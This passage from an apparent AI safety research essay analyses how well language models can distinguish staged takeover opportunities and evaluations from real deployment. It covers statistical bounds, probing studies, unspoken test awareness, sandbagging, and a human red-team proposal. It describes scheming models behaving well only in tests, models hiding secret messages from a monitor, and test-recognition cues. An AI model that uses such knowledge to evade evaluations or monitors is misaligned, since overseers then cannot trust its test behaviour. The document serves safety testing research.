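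They recommend reporting how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags very few non-members, for example at most 1 in 1,000. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) repeats the criticism that AUC includes false-alarm rates above 10%, where a detector's performance has little bearing on a practical attack. For takeover options, the equivalent score is the share of real options that a detector identifies while mistaking almost no fakes for real ones.

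This score is better than AUC, but the permitted rate of false alarms has to be lower than the frequency of the mark. If 1 false alarm is allowed per 1,000 fakes, the detector in the example above would find 0.11% of real options and guessing would find 0.10%, a difference few testers would notice. If 1 is allowed per 100,000, the detector would find eleven times as many as guessing, but measuring a rate that low would take a very large number of fakes.

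Marked options may also be concentrated in one place. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. Snow could be rare across all the company's customers but present on nearly every trip this buyer takes. If the tests included no snow, no amount of testing could guarantee an estimate of this buyer's risk with an expected error below a quarter of the difference between the car's risk in snow and its risk elsewhere. Similarly, a mark found on 1 in 10,000 real options overall might be on every real option that arises at one customer.

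### The likelihood-ratio condition

A stricter standard deals with rare marks. For every input the model could meet, compare how likely it is among real options with how likely it is among fakes. Suppose no input is more than c times as likely among the real ones. Then

r ≤ c × f.

The real rate r is the sum, over all inputs, of the input's probability among real options times the model's chance of misbehaving on it. Replacing each input's probability among real options with c times its probability among fakes cannot lower the sum. The new sum is c times f, so r is at most c times f.

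If c is 2 and the model misbehaves on 0.3% of fakes, it misbehaves on at most 0.6% of real options. If its true rate on fakes is zero, its rate on real options is also zero. The advantage bound can guarantee this only if A is zero. The marked options in the earlier example break the condition for every value of c, because their probability among fakes is zero.

The condition also distinguishes between the two cases that each have an AUC of 0.83. With a single clue, the most suspicious inputs are about 4.9 times as likely among real options as among fakes (83% against 17%), so a model that misbehaved on 0.3% of fakes could misbehave on at most 1.5% of real options. With giveaways, there is no such limit, and the model could misbehave on about 42% of real options, even though this case has the lower advantage.

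The value of c also limits how sure the model can become that an option is real. Suppose a model initially estimates that 1 in 1,000 apparent takeover options is real. If c is 2, no input can justify raising that estimate above about 0.2%. A mark that appears only on real options would justify certainty.

Barber and Duchi (2014), in *Privacy and Statistical Risk*, set out the same choice between limiting differences and limiting ratios. They describe a scheme that picks one person at random from a database of n people and publishes that person's record. Replacing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most 1/n, so the scheme looks very private by the measure of differences when n is large, even though one person loses all privacy every time.

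The ratio condition can be too strict, however. Barber and Duchi show that adding ordinary bell-curve noise to an average fails it for any c, because of extreme results so improbable that nobody would worry about them. Fake takeover options would almost certainly fail it as well, since somewhere among the real ones there will be an input that no tester thought of. Privacy researchers therefore allow a remainder, which in this setting gives

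r ≤ c × f + d,

where d is the extra probability that the ratio does not cover. *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) gives the quantity that sets the smallest possible d for each c, called the hockey-stick divergence. It is the largest value, over all sets of inputs, of the set's probability among real options minus c times its probability among fakes. When c is 1, this is just the best possible advantage, and the formula becomes the advantage bound. As c rises, d falls, and if it reaches zero the ratio condition holds exactly.

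Testers can choose whichever c gives the most useful limit, but they should not dismiss a small d, because it may consist entirely of real options unlike anything in the tests. Barber and Duchi note that privacy researchers usually require the equivalent of d to shrink extremely fast as the database grows. The comparable requirement here would be that d times the number of real options the model will ever meet is much less than 1.

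### Recognising real situations and recognising tests

Recognising some tests as tests does much less damage if the model can never be sure that a real situation is real. Suppose half the fakes have a flaw that no real option has, such as a company with an absurd name, and the other half are exactly like the real options. Then c is only 2, although the fakes score poorly on the other two measures, with a best advantage of 0.5 and an AUC of 0.75. The model may behave well on every flawed fake because it recognises the flaw, but it cannot tell the other fakes from real options. Its real rate of misbehaviour is therefore at most twice its rate on fakes.

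Dilution becomes serious when few of the fakes are good. If 99% of the fakes are flawed, c is 100, and with a rate of 0.3% on fakes, the rate on real options could be as high as 30%. Testers who can identify the flawed fakes should discard them and calculate f from the rest.

Rare marks create the reverse problem. The fakes all look real, but some real options look more real than any fake, and adding more fakes of the same kind cannot help. Commenters on *A Framework for Eval Awareness* use the term "deployment awareness" for when a model is correctly convinced that it is in real use.

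An average score doesn't show which of these abilities a detector has. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple membership attack that was right 60% of the time. It was right only 48% of the time, worse than guessing, on the 1% of records it was most confident were members, but it was right every time on the 1% it was most confident were not members. An attack with those abilities swapped would be much more dangerous, with the same average accuracy. Testers who report how well a model detects evaluations should also report separately how reliably it identifies real situations, because that ability can leave dangerous behaviour untested.

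### Whose ability the bounds concern

Both bounds depend on what the model can detect, not on how convincing people find the fakes. The model may miss an implausible plot that people would notice, or pick up a statistical habit in the testers' prose that no person would see. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment in which leading models distinguished test transcripts from real ones better than chance, though the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. People might still miss some transcripts that the models caught, since a detector with a lower average score can recognise inputs that a better one misses.

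A model with a large advantage in telling fakes from real options might still behave identically on both, since it may recognise a test without acting on it. The bounds give the worst case that the model's abilities allow. Testers need that worst case if they don't trust the model, but it may be far from what the model would do.

A separate program that looks for differences between fake and real options can only partly substitute for knowing how well the model itself can tell them apart. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a standard measure of how much two collections of data differ, 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell them apart. When the two collections are the same size, this is exactly twice the classifier's advantage. The classifier may use details that the model ignores, which would make testers more worried than they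 need to be, or it may miss something the model would notice. Finding a classifier with an advantage of 0.3 proves that an advantage of at least 0.3 is possible, but failing to find a better classifier doesn't prove that the model can't do better.

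## Measuring which tests a model can tell from real use

To estimate how well a model can tell staged situations from real ones, researchers either ask it whether a transcript comes from a test or look for the distinction in the numbers it computes as it reads. They use almost only ordinary tests and ordinary chats or coding sessions, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well a model can recognize fake takeover options.

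### Asking the model

Researchers can measure awareness by showing the model transcripts of known origin and asking whether each comes from a test. They usually ask in several wordings, and the share of "test" answers is the transcript's score. Comparing the scores with the known origins gives an AUC.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, includes an early version of this exercise. It has 400 short prompts, half from tests and half from real use. One of them asks for a lecture on a project-planning technique. Because the prompts give a model so little text to go on, small changes in wording matter. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that even neutral paraphrases made 13 of 36 openly available models significantly less accurate.

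In a pilot study that Apollo Research supervised in early 2025, three researchers rated how realistic each of 198 prompts seemed, and models judged the same prompts. For both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation with the human ratings was about 0.6 on chat prompts and 0.8 on agentic ones, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task. The correlation between the two models was about 0.9. But the human raters often disagreed with each other, and their ratings measured how real a prompt seemed, not whether it came from real use. The pilot therefore showed that models and people tend to find the same things suspicious, but not that either can spot a test.

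Needham and colleagues instead used transcripts of known origin in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), which later work takes as its starting point. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, divided equally among chat tests, real chats, agentic tests and real agentic work. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the agentic transcripts. Chat transcripts were harder to classify, and the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on them, while two human reviewers scored 0.81.

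The human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agentic transcripts, which makes the model score of 0.95 less impressive. If people can sort the transcripts almost without error, the staged tasks were probably crude. The result shows that models can detect crude staging, but not how well they would do if the staging were more careful.

Models could often also tell what a test was for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the purpose 93% of the time when the question stated that the transcript was an evaluation, and 84% of the time when it didn't. When the question was open-ended, the model was still right nearly half the time. This matters because a model may respond quite differently to a test of ability and a test of safety, as the FORTRESS experiment showed.

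Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In 2026 *EvalDetectBench* tested twelve models on 746 transcripts, including some from the tests that developers now use in their system cards. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini scored lower than in Needham's study, but the transcripts were different, so this doesn't mean it got worse. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than its older ones. These companies have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher still.

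An AUC of 0.89 implies an advantage of at least 0.53 at some cutoff. So even if Opus 4.6 never misbehaved in these tests, the advantage bound would allow it to misbehave on more than half of comparable real inputs. Good behaviour in tests this easy to recognise cannot rule that out, although nobody is suggesting that Opus 4.6 misbehaves that often.

### How the question distorts the answer

Asking a model whether a conversation was a test suggests to the model that it might have been. Some models in Needham's study treated the question as evidence of a test, and all of the models labelled transcripts as tests too often. *EvalDetectBench* measured P(eval), the share of "test" answers, and found the same tendency. In one experiment, 60% of the answers about real coding conversations were "test" when the assistant was a Gemini model.

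For takeover options, mistaking real use for a test would be helpful, because it keeps the model from being sure that a real situation is real. But asking the model whether it is being tested may be causing the mistake, in which case the model would be much less suspicious when nobody asked.

Labelling too many transcripts as tests doesn't by itself lower the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If the question raises every transcript's score by the same amount, the order stays the same. But the AUC changes if the question's hint that a transcript may be a test affects ambiguous transcripts more than obvious ones. *EvalDetectBench* acknowledges that asking the model can't measure this effect, because every way of asking carries some hint. It also assumes that the model answers honestly, which neither it nor earlier work had tested.

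The wording of the question matters. The pilot tried 162 questions and found that one that worked well for one model and dataset often worked badly for another. Needham and colleagues used the same five questions for every model. *EvalDetectBench* tried every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20, picked the best combination for each model on a fifth of the transcripts, and found that a fixed set could understate a model's AUC by as much as 0.08. Some of its questions don't mention testing, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to hurt anyone in the real world.

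Similar questions can also measure different things. *EvalDetectBench* used transcripts from GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, and from a coding benchmark. When asked about the motivation behind them, GPT-5.4 almost always said it was to get a practical task done. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it said "a benchmark" more than 89% of the time. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of practical tasks. The answer about origin seems more relevant to a takeover option because it bears on whether the model's actions could have real consequences.

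### Labels that track the dataset

A high AUC shows that a model can separate two collections of text. The collections may differ in ways unrelated to testing, and a model can score well by detecting those differences.

The researchers had trouble finding records of real agentic work for the pilot, so they generated some with a single coding tool. In their analysis, a formal system prompt was a strong sign that an agentic task was real, apparently because that tool's prompts were formal. In the chat data, a formal system prompt had the opposite effect.

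The mix of transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* creates a similar shortcut. Chats make up 315 of its 413 test transcripts but only 188 of its 333 real ones, so a rule that called every chat a test and every agentic transcript real would have an AUC of about 0.60. The models did far better than this, but part of their advantage over guessing could come from the same imbalance.

How realistic a real transcript seems also depends on which model was the assistant. *EvalDetectBench* had six models judge one another's real conversations, and all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's the most realistic. The identity of the assistant accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. Replacing the last few messages with the judging model's own didn't remove the effect. *EvalDetectBench* recommends taking real transcripts from the same family of models as the one under test,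 and offers a statistical correction for testers who have none.

Format is probably the most serious of these confounds. Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, which people seldom type into a chatbot. To separate format from purpose, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, assembled four kinds of prompt:

- benchmark questions in their usual format
- real requests from users
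- real requests rewritten in a benchmark format
- opening lines from a test of conversational reasoning, which look like ordinary chat.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested open models on these prompts. The best AUC was 0.714 on the chat transcripts from Needham's study and 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts, where some models that had seemed good at detecting tests fell to roughly chance. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both had been recognising a layout, since they labelled more than 90% of the benchmark questions as tests but did the same for nearly all the reformatted user requests.

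None of the models in this comparison had more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), so it doesn't show that a leading model like Opus 4.6 also relies on layout. This matters because testers can easily change a test's layout to look like an ordinary request. That change would make tests much harder to recognise for a model that relies on layout, but not for one that detects implausible plots.

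### Reading the model's internals

A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. If the model distinguishes tests from real use, the difference should appear somewhere in these activations, even if the model never mentions it. Researchers can look for this difference with a linear probe.

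Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such probes for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 80 layers. They wrote pairs of texts that differed only in the final answer. For example, both texts in a pair ask whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and one answers yes while the other answers no. The researchers recorded the activations at the answer, averaged them separately for the "test" and "real use" texts, and subtracted one average from the other:

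v = average activation for "test" − average activation for "real use".

The researchers then scaled v to a standard length. This list of numbers is the probe, which represents a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new prompt, they multiplied each token's activations by the matching entries of v, added up the products, and averaged the totals over the tokens. The average measures how far the prompt lies along the direction, and a threshold separates test-like prompts from the rest.

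Six sets of training texts and 80 layers gave the researchers 480 probes to choose from. They scored the probes on the Situational Awareness Dataset, and the one they used from then on had an AUC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length alone scored 0.584, and a probe trained on yes and no answers without questions scored 0.682. So part of the chosen probe's success may have nothing to do with tests. Its score is also a little inflated, because the researchers used the same prompts to pick the best layer and to report the result.

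Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classed as test-like all the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about sandbagging and 81% of those involving role-play. It classed only 37% of those about lying that way, perhaps because they were shorter and closer to real situations. If the probe is accurate, most of these tests already look artificial to a fairly old model.

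Devbunova's experiments give some reason to doubt readings of this kind. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained to separate benchmark questions from real user requests classed 94.5% of the reformatted real requests as tests, but none of the conversational test lines. When Devbunova trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt, it classed only 7.2% of the reformatted requests as tests and correctly identified all the conversational test lines.

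The improvement may be less complete than it looks. All the conversational lines came from one dataset, and one model rewrote all the reformatted requests, so the second probe could have learned to recognise that dataset and that model's style. Testing it on more examples from the same sources would not reveal this. Nguyen's training texts came in pairs with the same format, which avoided the problem with Devbunova's first probe. But the prompts used to score Nguyen's probe were not matched in pairs, and could still differ in format.

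Probes can also give different results for whole classes of safety tests. Devbunova's two probes labelled every prompt in two well-known collections of harmful requests as real use, whereas Nguyen's labelled most of the deception prompts as test-like. The models and prompts were different, so these results don't contradict each other. But a developer who relied on a single probe could conclude that a model can tell nearly all its safety tests from real use, or none of them.

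A model sometimes seems to have information that it doesn't use when asked whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that probes kept an AUC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance. *EvalDetectBench* treats a model's performance when asked as an upper limit on its awareness, on the grounds that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The probe results cast doubt on that limit. A model's later computations could still use a distinction that it represents but fails to report, although a successful probe doesn't show that they do.

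### Whether larger models are more aware

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claimed that awareness grows predictably with model size, which would let developers forecast how well their next model would recognise tests. They applied Nguyen's method to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, took the best layer in each, and plotted how far its AUC was from 0.5. The distance grew with size, and they describe the trend as a power law, in which multiplying the size by a given factor always multiplies the distance by a fixed factor.

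Several problems weaken this claim. The study left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, because other research had suggested that they had seen some benchmarks in training. The largest Gemma model was an outlier even among the remaining models. Changing the template that formats one model's conversations greatly changed its score. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so taking the best layer gives them more chances to score high by luck.

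Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen again, testing six sizes of it alongside three of Gemma and two of Llama. Manek scored probes on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, then asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUC | Correct when asked |
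|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

With 400 prompts, the sampling error on each AUC is roughly 0.025, so the smaller differences among the Qwen models mean little. Gemma's fall from 0.756 to 0.586 is much too large to be sampling error. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored about the same as Nguyen's measure of prompt length, while Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the table, scored highest. Manek checked whether the models had memorised the prompts, which might have explained the odd Qwen results, and found no sign of it.

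The table again shows that the two kinds of measurement can give very different results. Llama 3.2 1B has the best probe score but does no better than chance when asked. This is partly because it struggles to follow instructions, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. An AUC and a percentage of correct answers also aren't directly comparable, because a model that ranks prompts well can still get many wrong by answering "test" too often.

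In both Qwen and Gemma, the layer with the clearest signal was near the end of the network in smaller models but much nearer the start in the largest. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. But in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best layer was only about 2% of the way through the network, where the model has done almost no processing, so a probe there may be detecting little more than vocabulary.

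Training seems to affect how well a model can tell tests from real use more than size does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that when models were asked to tell the two apart, instruction training raised their AUC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07. Letting models reason at length before answering made no reliable difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* followed the open Olmo models through their training and found that a probe could already separate tests from real use before any instruction training. The probe did much better after the models learned from examples of good answers, and changed little in later stages. These results suggest that developers should measure each new model, and probably each major stage of its training, rather than extrapolate from its size.

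### Detecting suspicion that a model does not state

A model can become better at recognising tests while remarking on them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility of a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Counting only the unprompted remarks would have suggested that awareness had fallen.

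Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for suspicion that a model does not state. One copy of the model describes an activation in ordinary English, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. They reason that a description good enough to rebuild an activation from must capture much of what the activation contained.

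The descriptions suggest that Claude models suspect tests much more often than they say. The descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, these signs appeared 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. On real conversations from Anthropic's chat service, the figure was under 1%. In one run of the blackmail scenario, the model voiced no suspicion, but a description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

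These descriptions can be wrong. Some mention details that are not in the conversation, and Anthropic advises reading them for recurring themes rather than trusting single statements. The training also rewards a description only for helping to rebuild an activation, which is not the same as reporting a belief. A copy of Claude that recognises a well-known coding problem from the activation might add the word "evaluation" from its own inference. The low figure for real chats is some reassurance, but those chats differ from coding benchmarks in subject as well as purpose.

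For Mythos Preview, the figure of 7.6% of audit turns with signs of awareness came mainly from descriptions of this kind. As a closer comparison, Anthropic ran the same check on 465 transcripts of its staff's coding work, about 2,700 turns, and found unspoken awareness in seven turns, or 0.3%. It warned that false alarms might be more common in real situations with higher stakes. A real takeover option would be such a situation. Anthropic also built a conventional probe as a cross-check, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

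The two methods did agree on some cases. In one, an operator had set the model up as a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused twice, and its written reasoning discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation, but the descriptions referred to a safety evaluation in which the user was escalating the manipulation. The written reasons may well have been sincere, and the model might have refused a real buyer just as firmly, but a tester who read only the transcript would not have known that either was in doubt.

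Researchers trying to detect a model's unspoken suspicion have nothing to check their results against, because nobody knows for certain which prompts made the model suspicious. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training a model to print a section sign (§) whenever it believed it was being evaluated. They generated about 164,000 documents describing a fictional family of models that do this, and trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on them. They then trained it to stop discussing either tests or the sign in its reasoning. When they told the model that it belonged to the fictional family, it printed the sign on nearly 100% of the questions from one general-knowledge benchmark and on 15% of a sample of real chats. When they added that it was not in an evaluation, the rate dropped below 1% on every set of prompts.

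The researchers tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. Across four sets of prompts, the best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.66. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce, reached 0.72. Activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.63. Each figure is for the best of several versions, so a tester choosing a version in advance might do worse. On one of the four sets, all three tools performed close to chance.

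This is discouraging, though the sign may be an imperfect measure of the model's suspicion. It appeared mostly after exam-like questions, and on only 5% of the prompts in a collection of harmful requests. The researchers trained the model on benchmark questions with the sign and ordinary chats without it, so the model may partly have learned to print the sign in response to a format. If so, a tool could detect suspicion even if it failed to predict the sign. The experiment also did not include Anthropic's written descriptions, which still have no comparable check.

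### Stated, represented and acted-on awareness

A model can state that it is being tested, represent that fact internally, or behave differently because of it. Any of these can happen without the others.

Models often seem to represent internally that a prompt is a test without mentioning it in their responses. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined six open models and found that probes separated tests from real use with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark contained no hint that it had noticed a test. The correlation between the probe's scores and the presence of such hints was below 0.19 for every model and layer, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. However, all the prompts came from one benchmark and very few responses contained hints, so there was too little variation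 to reveal much of a correlation.

Given the same weak correlation, a model could say "this may be a test" out of a habit of phrasing picked up in training, with little internal representation of being tested. However, that representation can also produce such remarks. When the researchers added the probe's direction to a model's activations, its average score for stated awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points depending on the model.

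A model can also behave differently in tests without concluding that it is in one. It may refuse less often simply because a request is hypothetical. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* gave an 8-billion-parameter model 2,587 pairs of prompts that posed the same task as either real or hypothetical. It flatly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones, mostly giving ambiguous answers instead. Its reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in only 3.9% of the hypothetical cases.

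Another result from that paper is hard to explain by test awareness. Across 35 models, telling the model that a harmful request was a real situation lowered compliance by 5.8 percentage points on average, and telling it that a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance by 4.8 points. If the models had been distinguishing tests from real use, the two statements should have had opposite effects. It seems more likely that both just made the request sound serious.

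A model can also know about a test and carry on as before. In the honeypot experiment by peralice, adding a line that announced a benchmark sharply reduced cheating in Claude Fable 5.2 but barely affected Fable 5.1. OpenAI researchers found something similar with agents on long tasks. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance. Telling it the evaluation's objective changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

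Hsu and Arnesen also compared the tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six of their models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. These models may have been trying to pass a different test from the one they were given. Measuring only whether a model has recognised a test would not reveal this, since two models could be equally sure they were being tested and behave in opposite ways.

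A model that recognises a coding benchmark but behaves as usual may have nothing to gain there by behaving differently. A takeover option could give it a reason to start using its ability to tell tests from real use.

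## Estimating what an untrusted model could detect

The advantage bound requires an upper limit on how well a model could tell fake options from real ones. An ordinary awareness score gives only a lower limit, since the model might do better with a better question or a stronger motive. *EvalDetectBench* elicits awareness with prompts rather than fine-tuning to avoid overestimating it, which makes sense for comparing models. For takeover options, however, overestimating the ability is safer than underestimating it.

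Sandbagging is one obstacle to finding an upper limit. To look ignorant on a question with two possible answers, a model has to give answers unrelated to what it noticed, such as calling every transcript real. If it answered wrongly every time, its AUC would be 0, and testers could swap its answers to get a perfect detector. Testers might try to catch sandbagging by showing the model tests that range from blatant to subtle and noting where it stops recognising them, but a model that expected this could choose where to start failing.

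The other obstacle is a lack of data, because a model that nobody has deployed has no record of real use.

### Every sample of deployment is another test

The safe-to-dangerous shift makes it hard to build convincing fakes and to find out how convincing they are. To measure directly whether a model can tell tests from real use, testers need examples of both, but they can't get examples of real use without deploying the model, and they don't want to deploy it until they know whether it is scheming. They can stage a deployment and ask the model to tell it apart from the tests, but the staged deployment has to be safe, so it is a test too. A capable model could recognise both as tests, do no better than chance at telling them apart, and still recognise a real deployment.

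Developers have records of older models at work. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute used its own staff's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code as examples of real deployment. For new models, *EvalDetectBench* offers a correction based on other models' transcripts. It rescales their scores to match the average and spread in the new model's family, then gives them a weight of 10%. This reduces bias from other assistants' style, though testers still need some transcripts from the same family to set the scale. But no older record shows the new model in a position to do serious harm, or doing work that people would hand over only to a more capable system.

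Testers who use a probe to read the model's internals would still need cases of real deployment to check that the probe responds correctly to them.

Testers could argue indirectly that a model cannot tell a real test from a real deployment. They would need to show that a staged test and a staged deployment are easier to tell apart, and that the model fails even at that. The logic is sound, but the testers would have to know how hard the real task is, and one oversight could make it trivial. For example, if they forgot to set any test scenarios in the following year, the model could recognise a deployment from the date alone.

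A reliable measure of realism is probably about as hard to find as a solution to the alignment problem, because it would let developers build undetectable tests, and such tests would solve much of that problem.

### People in the model's place

As a partial answer, a group of safety researchers proposed in 2026 that trusted people look for differences between a test and a real deployment, since it isn't safe to let an untrusted model explore a real deployment to find them. If skilled people with AI tools can't tell the two apart, a model of about the same ability probably can't either. The procedure has four steps.

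1. Testers build proxy tests, which are versions of the real tests that people can work in, and proxy deployments, in which people have coding tools, the internet and a computing cluster that runs whatever jobs they submit.
2. A red team, meaning a group whose job is to find weaknesses, works in both and tries to determine which is which. Its members might check whether a tool returns realistic information.
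3. Testers label the transcripts of these sessions correctly and fine-tune a language model to classify them.
4. They score the people and the classifier, using transcripts that the classifier has not seen, and take the better result as their estimate of what the model could detect.

The procedure works around the safe-to-dangerous shift because the danger of an environment depends partly on who is in it. Companies give employees free use of computing clusters every day, even when they would not give an untrusted model the same access. The proxy deployments can therefore include real access that tests of the untrusted model must leave out. They still don't include a chance to overpower every institution that could intervene, so they are more like risky deployments than extreme takeover options.

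The researchers train the classifier on some kinds of test and score it on others. Otherwise, it could score well by using information the model may not have about which tests the developers happened to write. For example, if the tests offer chances to escape over a network but none to sabotage a monitoring system, while deployments offer both, the classifier could learn to label anything with a monitoring system as real. But if the model does have information about which kinds of test exist, perhaps from descriptions in its training data, the score will underestimate what the model could detect.

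The researchers compare the human red team with three other ways of collecting transcripts.

| Who explores | Strength of the evidence | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a classifier reads only the prompts) | Weak | Completely safe | Cheap |
| A weaker model already in use | Stronger | Slightly risky | Fairly cheap |
| A human red team | An upper limit | Safe | Expensive |
| The untrusted model itself | The true answer | As risky as possible | Fairly cheap |

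A classifier that reads only prompts is a useful filter because any test it catches is plainly unrealistic, but a test it misses may still be easy to recognise. Using a model that is already deployed adds little risk, because its developer has accepted the risk of releasing it. However, that model is weaker than the untrusted one, and it may not try hard to work out whether it is in a test unless testers tell it to. Letting the untrusted model explore would show what it can detect, but that would mean taking the risk that the tests are meant to avoid.

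Using people is expensive partly because it takes many transcripts to put a tight limit on a classifier's possible advantage. If a classifier does no better than guessing on 500 unseen transcripts of each kind, its true advantage could still be as high as about 0.05, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.02 would take about 3,400 transcripts of each kind. If each took an expert one day, the total would be 6,800 days, not counting the transcripts used for training.

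Even that would not rule out rare signs that a deployment is real, such as far more AI agents than a test could hold. If people found no such sign in 3,400 proxy deployments, up to about 1 in 1,100 real deployments could still contain one, at the same confidence level. That is nearly 900,000 out of a billion deployments.

### Whether people explore as well as the model

The upper limit holds only if the red team, with its classifier, is at least as good as the model at finding evidence and drawing conclusions from it.

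People would probably not be good enough at drawing conclusions on their own. Language models have long been better than people at predicting the next word of a text, and they can infer a surprising amount about a writer from a short passage, an ability researchers call truesight. The classifier is meant to supply this ability. If testers build it from the model they are worried about, it can notice the details that model would notice in the transcripts people produce. This is safe because the classifier only reads the transcripts and can't take actions.

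The evidence on exploring is mixed. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper presented in 2026, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues gave people and models the same tests of getting round oversight. One test was to slip secret information into e-mails when a monitor scanned only some of them. The seven people tended to keep looking for subtler wording until they ran out of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about 35% of the time, and in those cases it had responded to repeated failure by questioning its strategy and systematically testing how the monitor worked. In another test, a fallible monitor read every e-mail, and people succeeded 56% of the time, compared with about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

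Neither test involved detecting a fake environment, but finding out what a monitor checks is similar work. The results suggest that people can miss a line of enquiry that a model would find. In a third test, which was long and complicated, people scored lower than the researchers expected, possibly because they took it less seriously than the models did. A bored red team would underestimate the limit of what a model could detect.

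The proposal's main acknowledged gap is that a model might combine the two skills, using truesight to guide its exploration. It might notice something odd in a user's phrasing and ask a question that only a real employee could answer. A person who had not noticed the oddity would never ask, so the answer would appear in no transcript, and the classifier could not learn from it. The proposal offers no strong evidence about whether current models can do this.

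For these reasons, the proposal covers only AI systems at roughly the level of human experts. A system well beyond that level could think of checks that no red team would try. The restriction concerns ability at certain tasks whose results are hard to verify, so a model could outdo every expert at problems with checkable answers and still fall within it. Even with this restriction, the proposal would be useful. Developers would like to use models they trust to monitor stronger ones they don't, and without any trusted model they might have to pay people to review every action.

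### How closely the proxies must resemble the real thing

The argument involves four sets of environments: real tests, real deployments, proxy tests and proxy deployments. A scheming model would gain by finding differences between the real tests and the real deployments, so it would look for them. Nobody gains by exploiting the differences between the proxies and the real environments they stand for, so the researchers expect most of those differences only to add noise, or to help the red team and make the limit looser than necessary.

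For example, simulated users in a test may reply faster than real ones. People would notice the difference, but a model can detect it only through what it reads. Testers can set a minimum delay for every reply, or have the classifier judge from transcripts alone. But a capable model might check the system clock or the program's logs, so people's advantage may be smaller than it seems.

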